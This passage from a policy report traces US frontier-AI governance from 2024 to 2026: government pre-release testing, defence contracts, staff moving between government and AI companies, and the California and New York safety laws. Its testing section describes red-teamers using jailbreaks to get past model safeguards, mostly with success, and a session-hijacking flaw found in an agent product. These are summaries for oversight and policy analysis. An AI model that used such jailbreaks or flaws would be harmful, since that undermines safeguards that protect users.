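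Anthropic offered the method to its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would be odd for a company trying to keep competitors out. But the Energy Department was becoming a customer as well as a tester. In 2025 one of its nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, expanded its use of Claude, and Anthropic called the deal a blueprint for other government research. No public record connects that sale with the tests, though the NNSA has not published its full test results.

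### The agreements of August 2024

The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after Biden's 2023 order, had a wider brief. On 29 August 2024 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements did not legally bind either company.

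The timing of the agreements has made some people suspicious, because a day earlier the California Assembly had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported the agreements in the context of the bill. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Altman, welcoming his company's agreement, said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. OpenAI seems to have used an unenforceable federal arrangement as an argument against an enforceable state law, which fits the weak-rules thesis. The thesis fits Anthropic less well, since the company's chief executive had told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Federal officials had also been planning such tests since 2023, so the bill might explain the date of the agreements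 but not their existence.

### How a pre-release test works

The first published example was the American and British institutes' joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That test and NIST's later descriptions show roughly the following sequence.

1. The developer gives the testers access to the model. It often supplies a version with reduced safeguards or none, so that they can see what the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse.
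2. The testers choose which dangers to look for. For Sonnet, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) lists biology, hacking, software development and the model's own safeguards.
3. They set the model tasks, sometimes with tools such as software for analysing DNA, and compare its scores with those of earlier models or human experts.
4. They attack the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer a request that it should refuse.
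5. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix.
6. They share findings with other agencies, and may or may not publish them.

The testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. They also found that Sonnet could match human experts on some biological research tasks when it had the right tools. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, considered both findings alarming. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes published their results on 19 November, so the public learned about the weakness four weeks after the release.

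The agreements gave the institute no power to stop the release. Under the mandatory testing that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the government's evaluator still could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's proposal, which came eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

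Government testing can change a product even when the testers have no veto. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American testers found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. Anthropic gave both governments early versions of the filters it uses to stop jailbreaks, and wrote that government red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. These accounts come from companies that want to look responsible, and NIST (2025), whose officials want to look useful, pointed readers to both companies' posts as evidence of its own work. But OpenAI described a specific repair to a flaw that would have been dangerous to users. The developers did get skilled security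 testing at public expense, but the public did not lose by it, because the developers' customers got safer software.

### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum on AI that combined testing and buying in one policy. He named the AI Safety Institute as the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing, and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The NSA was to develop classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) linked the work on Claude to the Energy Department's instruction.

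In the same memorandum, Biden ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to make it easier for companies without defence experience to become suppliers. He also directed intelligence agencies to help protect developers from foreign spies. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Part of the memorandum is classified.

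This is good evidence for one half of the security-alliance thesis, because the same agencies now had orders to examine the developers' products and to buy more of them. It is harder to say whether this harmed the public. Armies need to know the dangers of the technology they use, and they routinely test the equipment they buy. But an army usually writes its requirements first and can reject equipment that fails. Under the memorandum, the tests remained voluntary, and a model could fail a safety test without losing any sales.

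### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's new duties, which are to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and assess Chinese and other foreign models. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which gives it a conflict of interest because it tests American products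 too.

In March 2025, OpenAI had suggested a similar arrangement to the White House, in which a reimagined AI Safety Institute could give companies a single "front door" to the federal government and companies would get protection from state laws in exchange. Lutnick's "primary point of contact" resembles that proposal, but Biden had used almost the same phrase in his memorandum five months before OpenAI's letter, so the White House would probably have kept the arrangement without OpenAI's request. Lutnick's announcement did not include the protection from state laws, which OpenAI wanted more.

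Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to speed and competitiveness. By contrast, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation. MacKenzie was closer to the truth about testing. CAISI kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic in much the same areas, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not break the total down by developer or date. The 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and staff from other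 agencies take part through a joint task force on national security.

CAISI also depends on industry for some of its tests. Since February 2025 it has had a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI. The agreement first produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Government officials chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy said that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions. But Meta, a frontier developer, has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025, so it has a large stake in a company that helps write the government's tests for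 frontier developers. It is somewhat reassuring that Scale's finding was unflattering to the models, but the government would not need that reassurance if it had more staff of its own.

CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's hurry to comply with the same order. According to two former officials cited by the Associated Press, the White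 House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the White House's attention might bring more money.

In June 2026 the administration also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out a new executive order that gave the NSA a larger role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, attributed the pause to concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that public findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

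The pause was only partial. CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and on 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its user. The models in the CAISI reports that Budd cited were also Chinese. If that pattern continues, the public will hear about the faults of Chinese models but little about those of OpenAI's or Google's. American developers would benefit, but there is no sign that they asked for this. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the pause became public.

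### Military sales and what they are worth

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare". The Intercept noticed that the company had removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure software, fitted its mission.

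Others followed that November, within two weeks of Biden's memorandum. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. Anthropic joined Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on a network cleared for secret information. In December OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that detect and shoot down drones. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, which refuse fewer requests involving classified material.

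The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling in July. The companies were to build prototypes for combat and office work. For most of them, even the full amount would have been small relative to revenue. The table uses Alphabet's reported revenue for Google, the annual revenue rates that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in mid-2025, and the revenue forecast for xAI that Bloomberg reported.

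| Developer | Yearly revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion | 0.06% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion | 4% |
| xAI | $0.5 billion | 40% |

These shares overstate the value of the awards. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, and a ceiling limits what the Pentagon can spend but doesn't commit it to spending that much. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract, it committed just under $2 million, which was 1% of the ceiling and 0.02% of the company's yearly revenue. OpenAI seems unlikely to change its position on national policy for that amount. A developer might still value the contract because it could bring security clearances for staff, serve as a recommendation to other cautious customers and make the developer difficult to replace. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini was available to some three million Pentagon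 personnel through a new internal website. In 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven technology companies to use AI on classified systems, according to an Associated Press article that CSET noted. By then the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic had broken down over the company's limits on military use.

The xAI award is the best candidate for favouritism. It was large for the company, and the Pentagon announced it within a week of xAI's chatbot, Grok, posting praise for Hitler. Elon Musk had worked in the White House until May. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon to explain the choice, citing a former Pentagon employee who said that xAI was added late to a list of companies under discussion for months. Musk had access and his company gained, but nobody has produced a request from him or a record of how officials chose. Three rivals received identical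 contract ceilings, which makes favouritism less likely but doesn't explain why xAI was reportedly added so late.

### Hires in both directions

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board four months later and sat on its safety and security committee. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity, which is a plausible reason because foreign spies would like to steal from the company. Edward Snowden, who had leaked the NSA's secrets in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI again. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, went to Anthropic to run its national security policy, and Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, took a similar post at OpenAI.

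Two of Anthropic's appointments are more awkward because the appointees had run agencies that tested its models. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, announced the 2024 agreements, left the government in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. Jill Hruby headed the NNSA when it began testing Claude, and in August 2025 she joined a council of former officials that advises Anthropic.

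An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, or may be strict to show how well she understands the subject. Kelly's record contains little evidence of leniency. Less than three months before she left, the institute she led published its finding that jailbreaks usually got past Claude's safeguards. There is no comparable published record for Hruby.

People have also moved from AI companies into government. Michael Kratsios went from Trump's first administration to a senior job at Scale AI, then returned to direct the White House science office in 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had decided to move in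 a different direction. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which had become a liability during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The episode shows how easily politics can determine who runs CAISI's tests, and Burns's past at Anthropic did not give the company lasting influence there.

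In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. Three days after they took their oaths, the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract. Officials must have negotiated it well before the ceremony, and the Army said it would keep the four away from projects that could profit them or their companies. Such a rule would do less to prevent the cultural capture Kwak describes, because the commissions make the executives members of the officers' own group and give them rank in it.

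### Has "safety" come to mean security?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In an October 2024 paper, *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that officials' concern with hypothetical AI-assisted weapons was distracting them from what armies already do with commercial models. These models contain personal data that could help with surveillance and targeting. They make errors that could kill civilians, and an enemy could tamper with the public data used to train them. *Mind the Gap* recommends that armed forces keep their systems separate from commercial models.

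Khlaaf and West added in 2025 that developers had replaced an older, stricter idea of safety. Engineers of defence systems traditionally decide how often a system may fail in a given use, then show that it meets that standard before anyone relies on it. A commander cannot use a test of whether a chatbot knows how to make nerve gas to estimate how often it will misidentify a truck. Khlaaf also doubted the nuclear tests, telling WIRED that if Claude had never learned nuclear secrets, its failure to reveal any would be little evidence that its safeguards worked.

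Developers reply that only the government can test for the worst dangers. Anthropic makes this argument about nuclear weapons, and OpenAI makes it more broadly, saying that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access. The argument is convincing on who should look for nuclear or biological risks. A university laboratory can't check a model's answers against classified weapons data, and nobody would want that data published to make such checks possible.

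The reply doesn't explain why developers should help write the tests. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that if the government's secret knowledge is the reason for testing, the government should do the testing itself. The government lacks enough skilled staff and access to models, but it could acquire both. She calls OpenAI's focus on catastrophe defensible, because the worst outcomes lie there, and also convenient, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, where regulation would cost a company that sells AI products the most.

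Federal work on frontier models did narrow, but industry probably didn't cause most of the narrowing. The 2024 test of Claude, under Biden, already covered only dangerous abilities and safeguards, while other parts of the government worked on discrimination and privacy under Executive Order 14110. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal that order, and its repeal left security testing as the main federal work on frontier models. Developers lobbied to keep the testing, and some welcomed the end of the other duties, but Trump's promise is enough to explain the repeal.

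Khlaaf's side has its best case on secrecy. Although hiding the details of a nuclear test protects the public, hiding how often an ordinary jailbreak succeeds, or the full terms on which a company lends its model to the government, mostly protects the company and the agency. The institute published that kind of information about Claude in 2024 without any known harm, so officials could do so again.

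## 2024 to 2026: state AI laws and the campaign for federal preemption

While federal agencies tested models under non-binding agreements, California state senator Scott Wiener tried to make safety precautions compulsory. The governor vetoed his first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. California and New York enacted milder laws than SB 1047 in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed one in 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI, Google and several investors asked the federal government to override state AI laws, while Anthropic fought the broadest attempt to do so.

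### SB 1047 and its opponents

In its final form SB 1047 covered a model only if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, the number in Biden's order, and had cost more than $100 million. Anyone who spent over $10 million adapting such a model became responsible for the new version. A developer had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, publish a redacted copy and follow it
- protect the model from thieves, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled
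- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

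Most large companies opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving away would not avoid it, and that it required little beyond what OpenAI had already promised. Google objected that some of the requirements were not technically feasible. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, told Wiener that his aim was laudable but that the bill would hinder investment and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in front of a competitive industry.

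Meta's objection had the most substance. Under the bill, it would have stayed responsible for any version of its open-weight Llama models that someone else had modified for less than $10 million. The duty of care covered those copies. The shutdown duty did not, because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained, it applied only to models that developers "directly control". Ball identified this problem with open-weight models, and it is the part of SB 1047 that best fits the barrier thesis. Small companies that built on Llama would have lost a valuable model if Meta had stopped releasing it. But OpenAI and Google, the closed developers that would have gained from that, were trying to defeat the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, said that California should probably pass it.

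### The amendments Anthropic obtained

Anthropic took a third position, telling Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, on 23 July 2024 that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing detailed rules before anything had gone wrong. The committee amended the bill three weeks later, and Wiener said the changes addressed Anthropic's core concerns.

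Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the amendments dropped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency. A nine-member board within that agency would take over governance, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic listed its remaining concerns in a second letter in August.

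| What Anthropic wanted | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Division removed, but the existing agency could set binding requirements for auditors |
| No enforcement before harm occurs | Penalties only after harm or when it was imminent, but the attorney general could still seek a court order earlier |
| No identity checks on cloud customers | Checks kept |
| More time to report incidents | 72 hours kept |
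| Narrower protection for whistleblowers | Broad protection kept |

This is the best-documented case in the state contests of a developer asking for a change that weakened a bill and getting it. Critics who accuse Anthropic of seeking heavy regulation seldom mention it. Whether the change hurt the public depends on what would have happened to the original bill, which would have let the state act earlier but might have died in committee. Even the weaker version did not satisfy other opponents. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for the improvements but told the Assembly's speaker that the bill's underlying construction still had substantial problems.

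### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it selected models by cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used it.

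Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress", whereas OpenAI's central objection had been that states should leave the subject to Washington. But Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of policy based on science. The institute had signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic a month earlier.

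CalChamber welcomed the veto, saying the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom had similar worries. Earlier that month he had said publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect on open-source developers, and he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor may reasonably care about his state's largest source of growth, and companies would not have needed to pay or persuade Newsom to do so.

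Newsom's stated reason for the veto fits less well with what he did next. If SB 1047's flaw was that it left out small models, the remedy was a law with a lower threshold or no threshold. The law he signed a year later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its main duties only on companies with large revenues. It differed from SB 1047 mainly in omitting the duties that companies had disliked most. This supports the weak-rules thesis, though Newsom could reply that requiring companies to disclose information burdens basic functions much less than requiring them to prevent harm.

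### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. The group's June 2025 report was nevertheless favorable to regulation and recommended disclosure, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and third-party assessment.

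Wiener turned most of this advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote, which left the law weaker than the experts had advised.

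New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Like SB 1047, that version prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the text with that of California's SB 53. In December she and the sponsors settled on a law that mostly follows SB 53 but keeps a shorter reporting deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

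| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, if risk is unreasonable | No | Yes, if risk is unreasonable | No |
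| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year, but said it would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. The final law made a much smaller concession, letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. OpenAI welcomed this provision after the signing. Meta called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz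 objected that the law set a precedent for states to govern a national market.

Anthropic was less supportive of the RAISE Act. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June that the bill was too broad and that the fines could endanger smaller companies, which the bill's sponsors denied. After Hochul secured her changes, Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke well of the act. Industry donors later funded super PAC spending to defeat its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, in a race for Congress.

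No document shows that a particular company asked Hochul for a particular cut. But in both California and New York, lawmakers or governors dropped the power to stop a release, and the final laws imposed disclosure duties that the leading developers could accept. The largest penalty in SB 53 equals 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that must write a framework. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which has yearly revenue of $350 billion, it is about 0.0003%. A company that valued secrecy might choose to pay the penalty, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also embarrass it.

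### Who the thresholds protect

For the barrier thesis to explain these laws, the thresholds should burden challengers more than the leading developers. Mostly they do the reverse.

SB 1047 required a model to pass two tests, one for operations and one for cost. On the assumptions used above for Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost about $70 million and escape the bill, and a developer would have to use

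($100 million ÷ $69.5 million) × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations

before the bill applied. The cost test would therefore have protected small companies as technology improved. SB 53 has no such test, so its fixed number of operations will take in more developers over time, which is the problem Ball described. But until such a company earns $500 million a year, it owes only the release reports and incident reports.

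The revenue test can exempt a rich company. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product to sell. Even if it trained the most dangerous model in the world, it would not have to publish a framework until its revenue reached the threshold. This exemption is a flaw in a safety law, and it makes the law a very poor barrier to entry. Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained in a letter that SB 53 focused on large developers and left out others with equally capable models. If established companies had designed the exemption to shut out rivals, their own associations would probably not have objected that it was too generous.

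The laws also impose little new burden on the leading developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published safety frameworks. A company that crosses the $500 million threshold has to produce one for the first time, which is a real disadvantage, but writing and following a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. A defender of the barrier thesis can answer that small duties lead to larger ones. That possibility is a reason to watch later bills, but the claim would need evidence from them.

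### OpenAI's request and the Senate's 99–1 vote

The campaign for preemption supports the weak-rules thesis better. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield cooperating companies from state laws, and counted 781 state AI bills. In response to the same White House call for ideas, Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models and for export rules that would not burden American companies. Both companies cited Chinese competition in their arguments.

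The case for a single standard has some merit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, found that American states disagree on definitions and scope, and warned that such details have often obstructed legislation. But most of the 781 bills covered matters such as deepfakes and had little to do with frontier risk. New York soon copied most of California's law on frontier risk, so state rules in that area differed little.

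In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, later wrote that this moratorium would have replaced the state laws "with essentially nothing". The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium too. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied it to federal money for broadband. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in The New York Times. He called ten years far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and asked for a federal transparency rule.

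On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests. Cruz had been negotiating a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and when she withdrew and the measure was clearly going to fail, he and its other supporters also voted to remove it. Even so, some of the richest companies in the world had asked a friendly Congress for the moratorium and failed to get it. Republican governors and state legislators had objected as strongly as Democrats, because it put their own laws on children's safety and musicians' voices at risk.

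By the end of 2025 the main participants had these records:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal preemption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Opposed the moratorium |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other compliance to count; welcomed the signed law | Asked for preemption |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the signed law positive | Lobbied for the moratorium |
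| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical | Supported preemption |

Anyone who claims that "the industry" wrote or blocked these laws therefore needs to name a company. Most of the money was on one side, and a critic can fairly say that most leading developers resisted binding state rules until the rules were mild, but can't count Anthropic's support for SB 53 as part of that campaign. Anthropic may still have been seeking its own advantage, and even if it acted well, that does not excuse the other developers.

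### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025 Clark published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, based on a speech he gave in Berkeley. He compared people facing AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought that people looking at AI had found something real. He wrote that advanced models were more like a mysterious creature than a predictable machine. He expected the models to keep improving, and argued that developers should share more of what they knew and that the public should press them to.

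David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied the next day on X. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered at greater length on 21 October. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, and that harming them would make no sense for the company. He repeated that he preferred a uniform federal standard but did not want to go ten years without one. He also listed areas where Anthropic agreed with Trump, including building power supplies faster and using AI in the armed forces.

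The dates contradict Sacks's claim about responsibility. Wiener wrote SB 1047 with the help of advocacy groups, and Anthropic's first major contribution was to ask for a weaker bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Clark was criticising it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only five days before the legislature's final vote. The company did help make that law respectable, since legislators could say that a leading developer was willing to accept it.

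The charge about start-ups is no stronger, for the reasons given above about the thresholds. Amodei's point about customers carries somewhat less weight because, as with Altman's licence, the rivals that matter are the few firms that might train a competing model. But SB 53 places lighter requirements on those firms until they are large.

The remaining charge is about motive. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so public alarm about AI may help it sell to cautious customers, and a law requiring published safety frameworks endorses its way of working. Clark's essay is only weak evidence that the alarm is insincere. He had been giving similar warnings for years, and the company lost the goodwill of the official with the most influence over the administration's AI policy because of the essay. Sacks also had interests of his own, including investments in AI companies, but neither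 side's interests make its argument wrong.

### Trump's executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws, this time possibly through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They dropped the idea within weeks. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure controversial and said that both sides were dug in (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). State legislators, unions, parents and religious leaders had opposed it.

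Trump then acted alone through an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they burdened interstate commerce. He told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also told Sacks and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not to override state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or the state's own purchases of AI.

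An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the state laws stayed in force unless a court agreed with the task force. Hochul announced her agreement on the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The order meets more of the tests for capture than anything else in these contests. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for preemption, officials moved towards it after Congress had refused, and an investor drafted the order. Carpenter and Moss also think executive action is more likely to reflect capture than a vote by an elected legislature. The main weakness in this evidence is that Trump and Sacks were hostile to AI regulation on principle, so they might well have attacked the state laws without being asked.

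On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI and from penalising developers when other people used their models unlawfully, and it opposed creating a new federal regulator. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and their power to protect children. The framework would have replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with very little regulation of frontier risk, as the weak-rules thesis predicts.

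### A federal bargain that Congress has not completed

Supporters of preemption could not pass it on its own, so some of them began to offer binding federal duties in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which opened with the governance of frontier models and a section on CAISI. The draft would put CAISI into statute but could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The override would last three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes those states' requirements as being "federalized". The Future of Privacy Forum judged in *Frontier AI Goes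 Federal* that the frontier provisions were the part of this very broad bill that mattered most to companies.

The draft legislation had little support. The Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour unions. The Institute for Law & AI said that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

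Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which partly met that criticism. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The bill would restore at federal level the audits that California's lawmakers had cut. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement kept by Capitol Releases, praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork", an argument that companies had used for years. But *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, quotes praise mostly from policy researchers and safety advocates, and none from a frontier developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, also wanted a guarantee that state laws would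 stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

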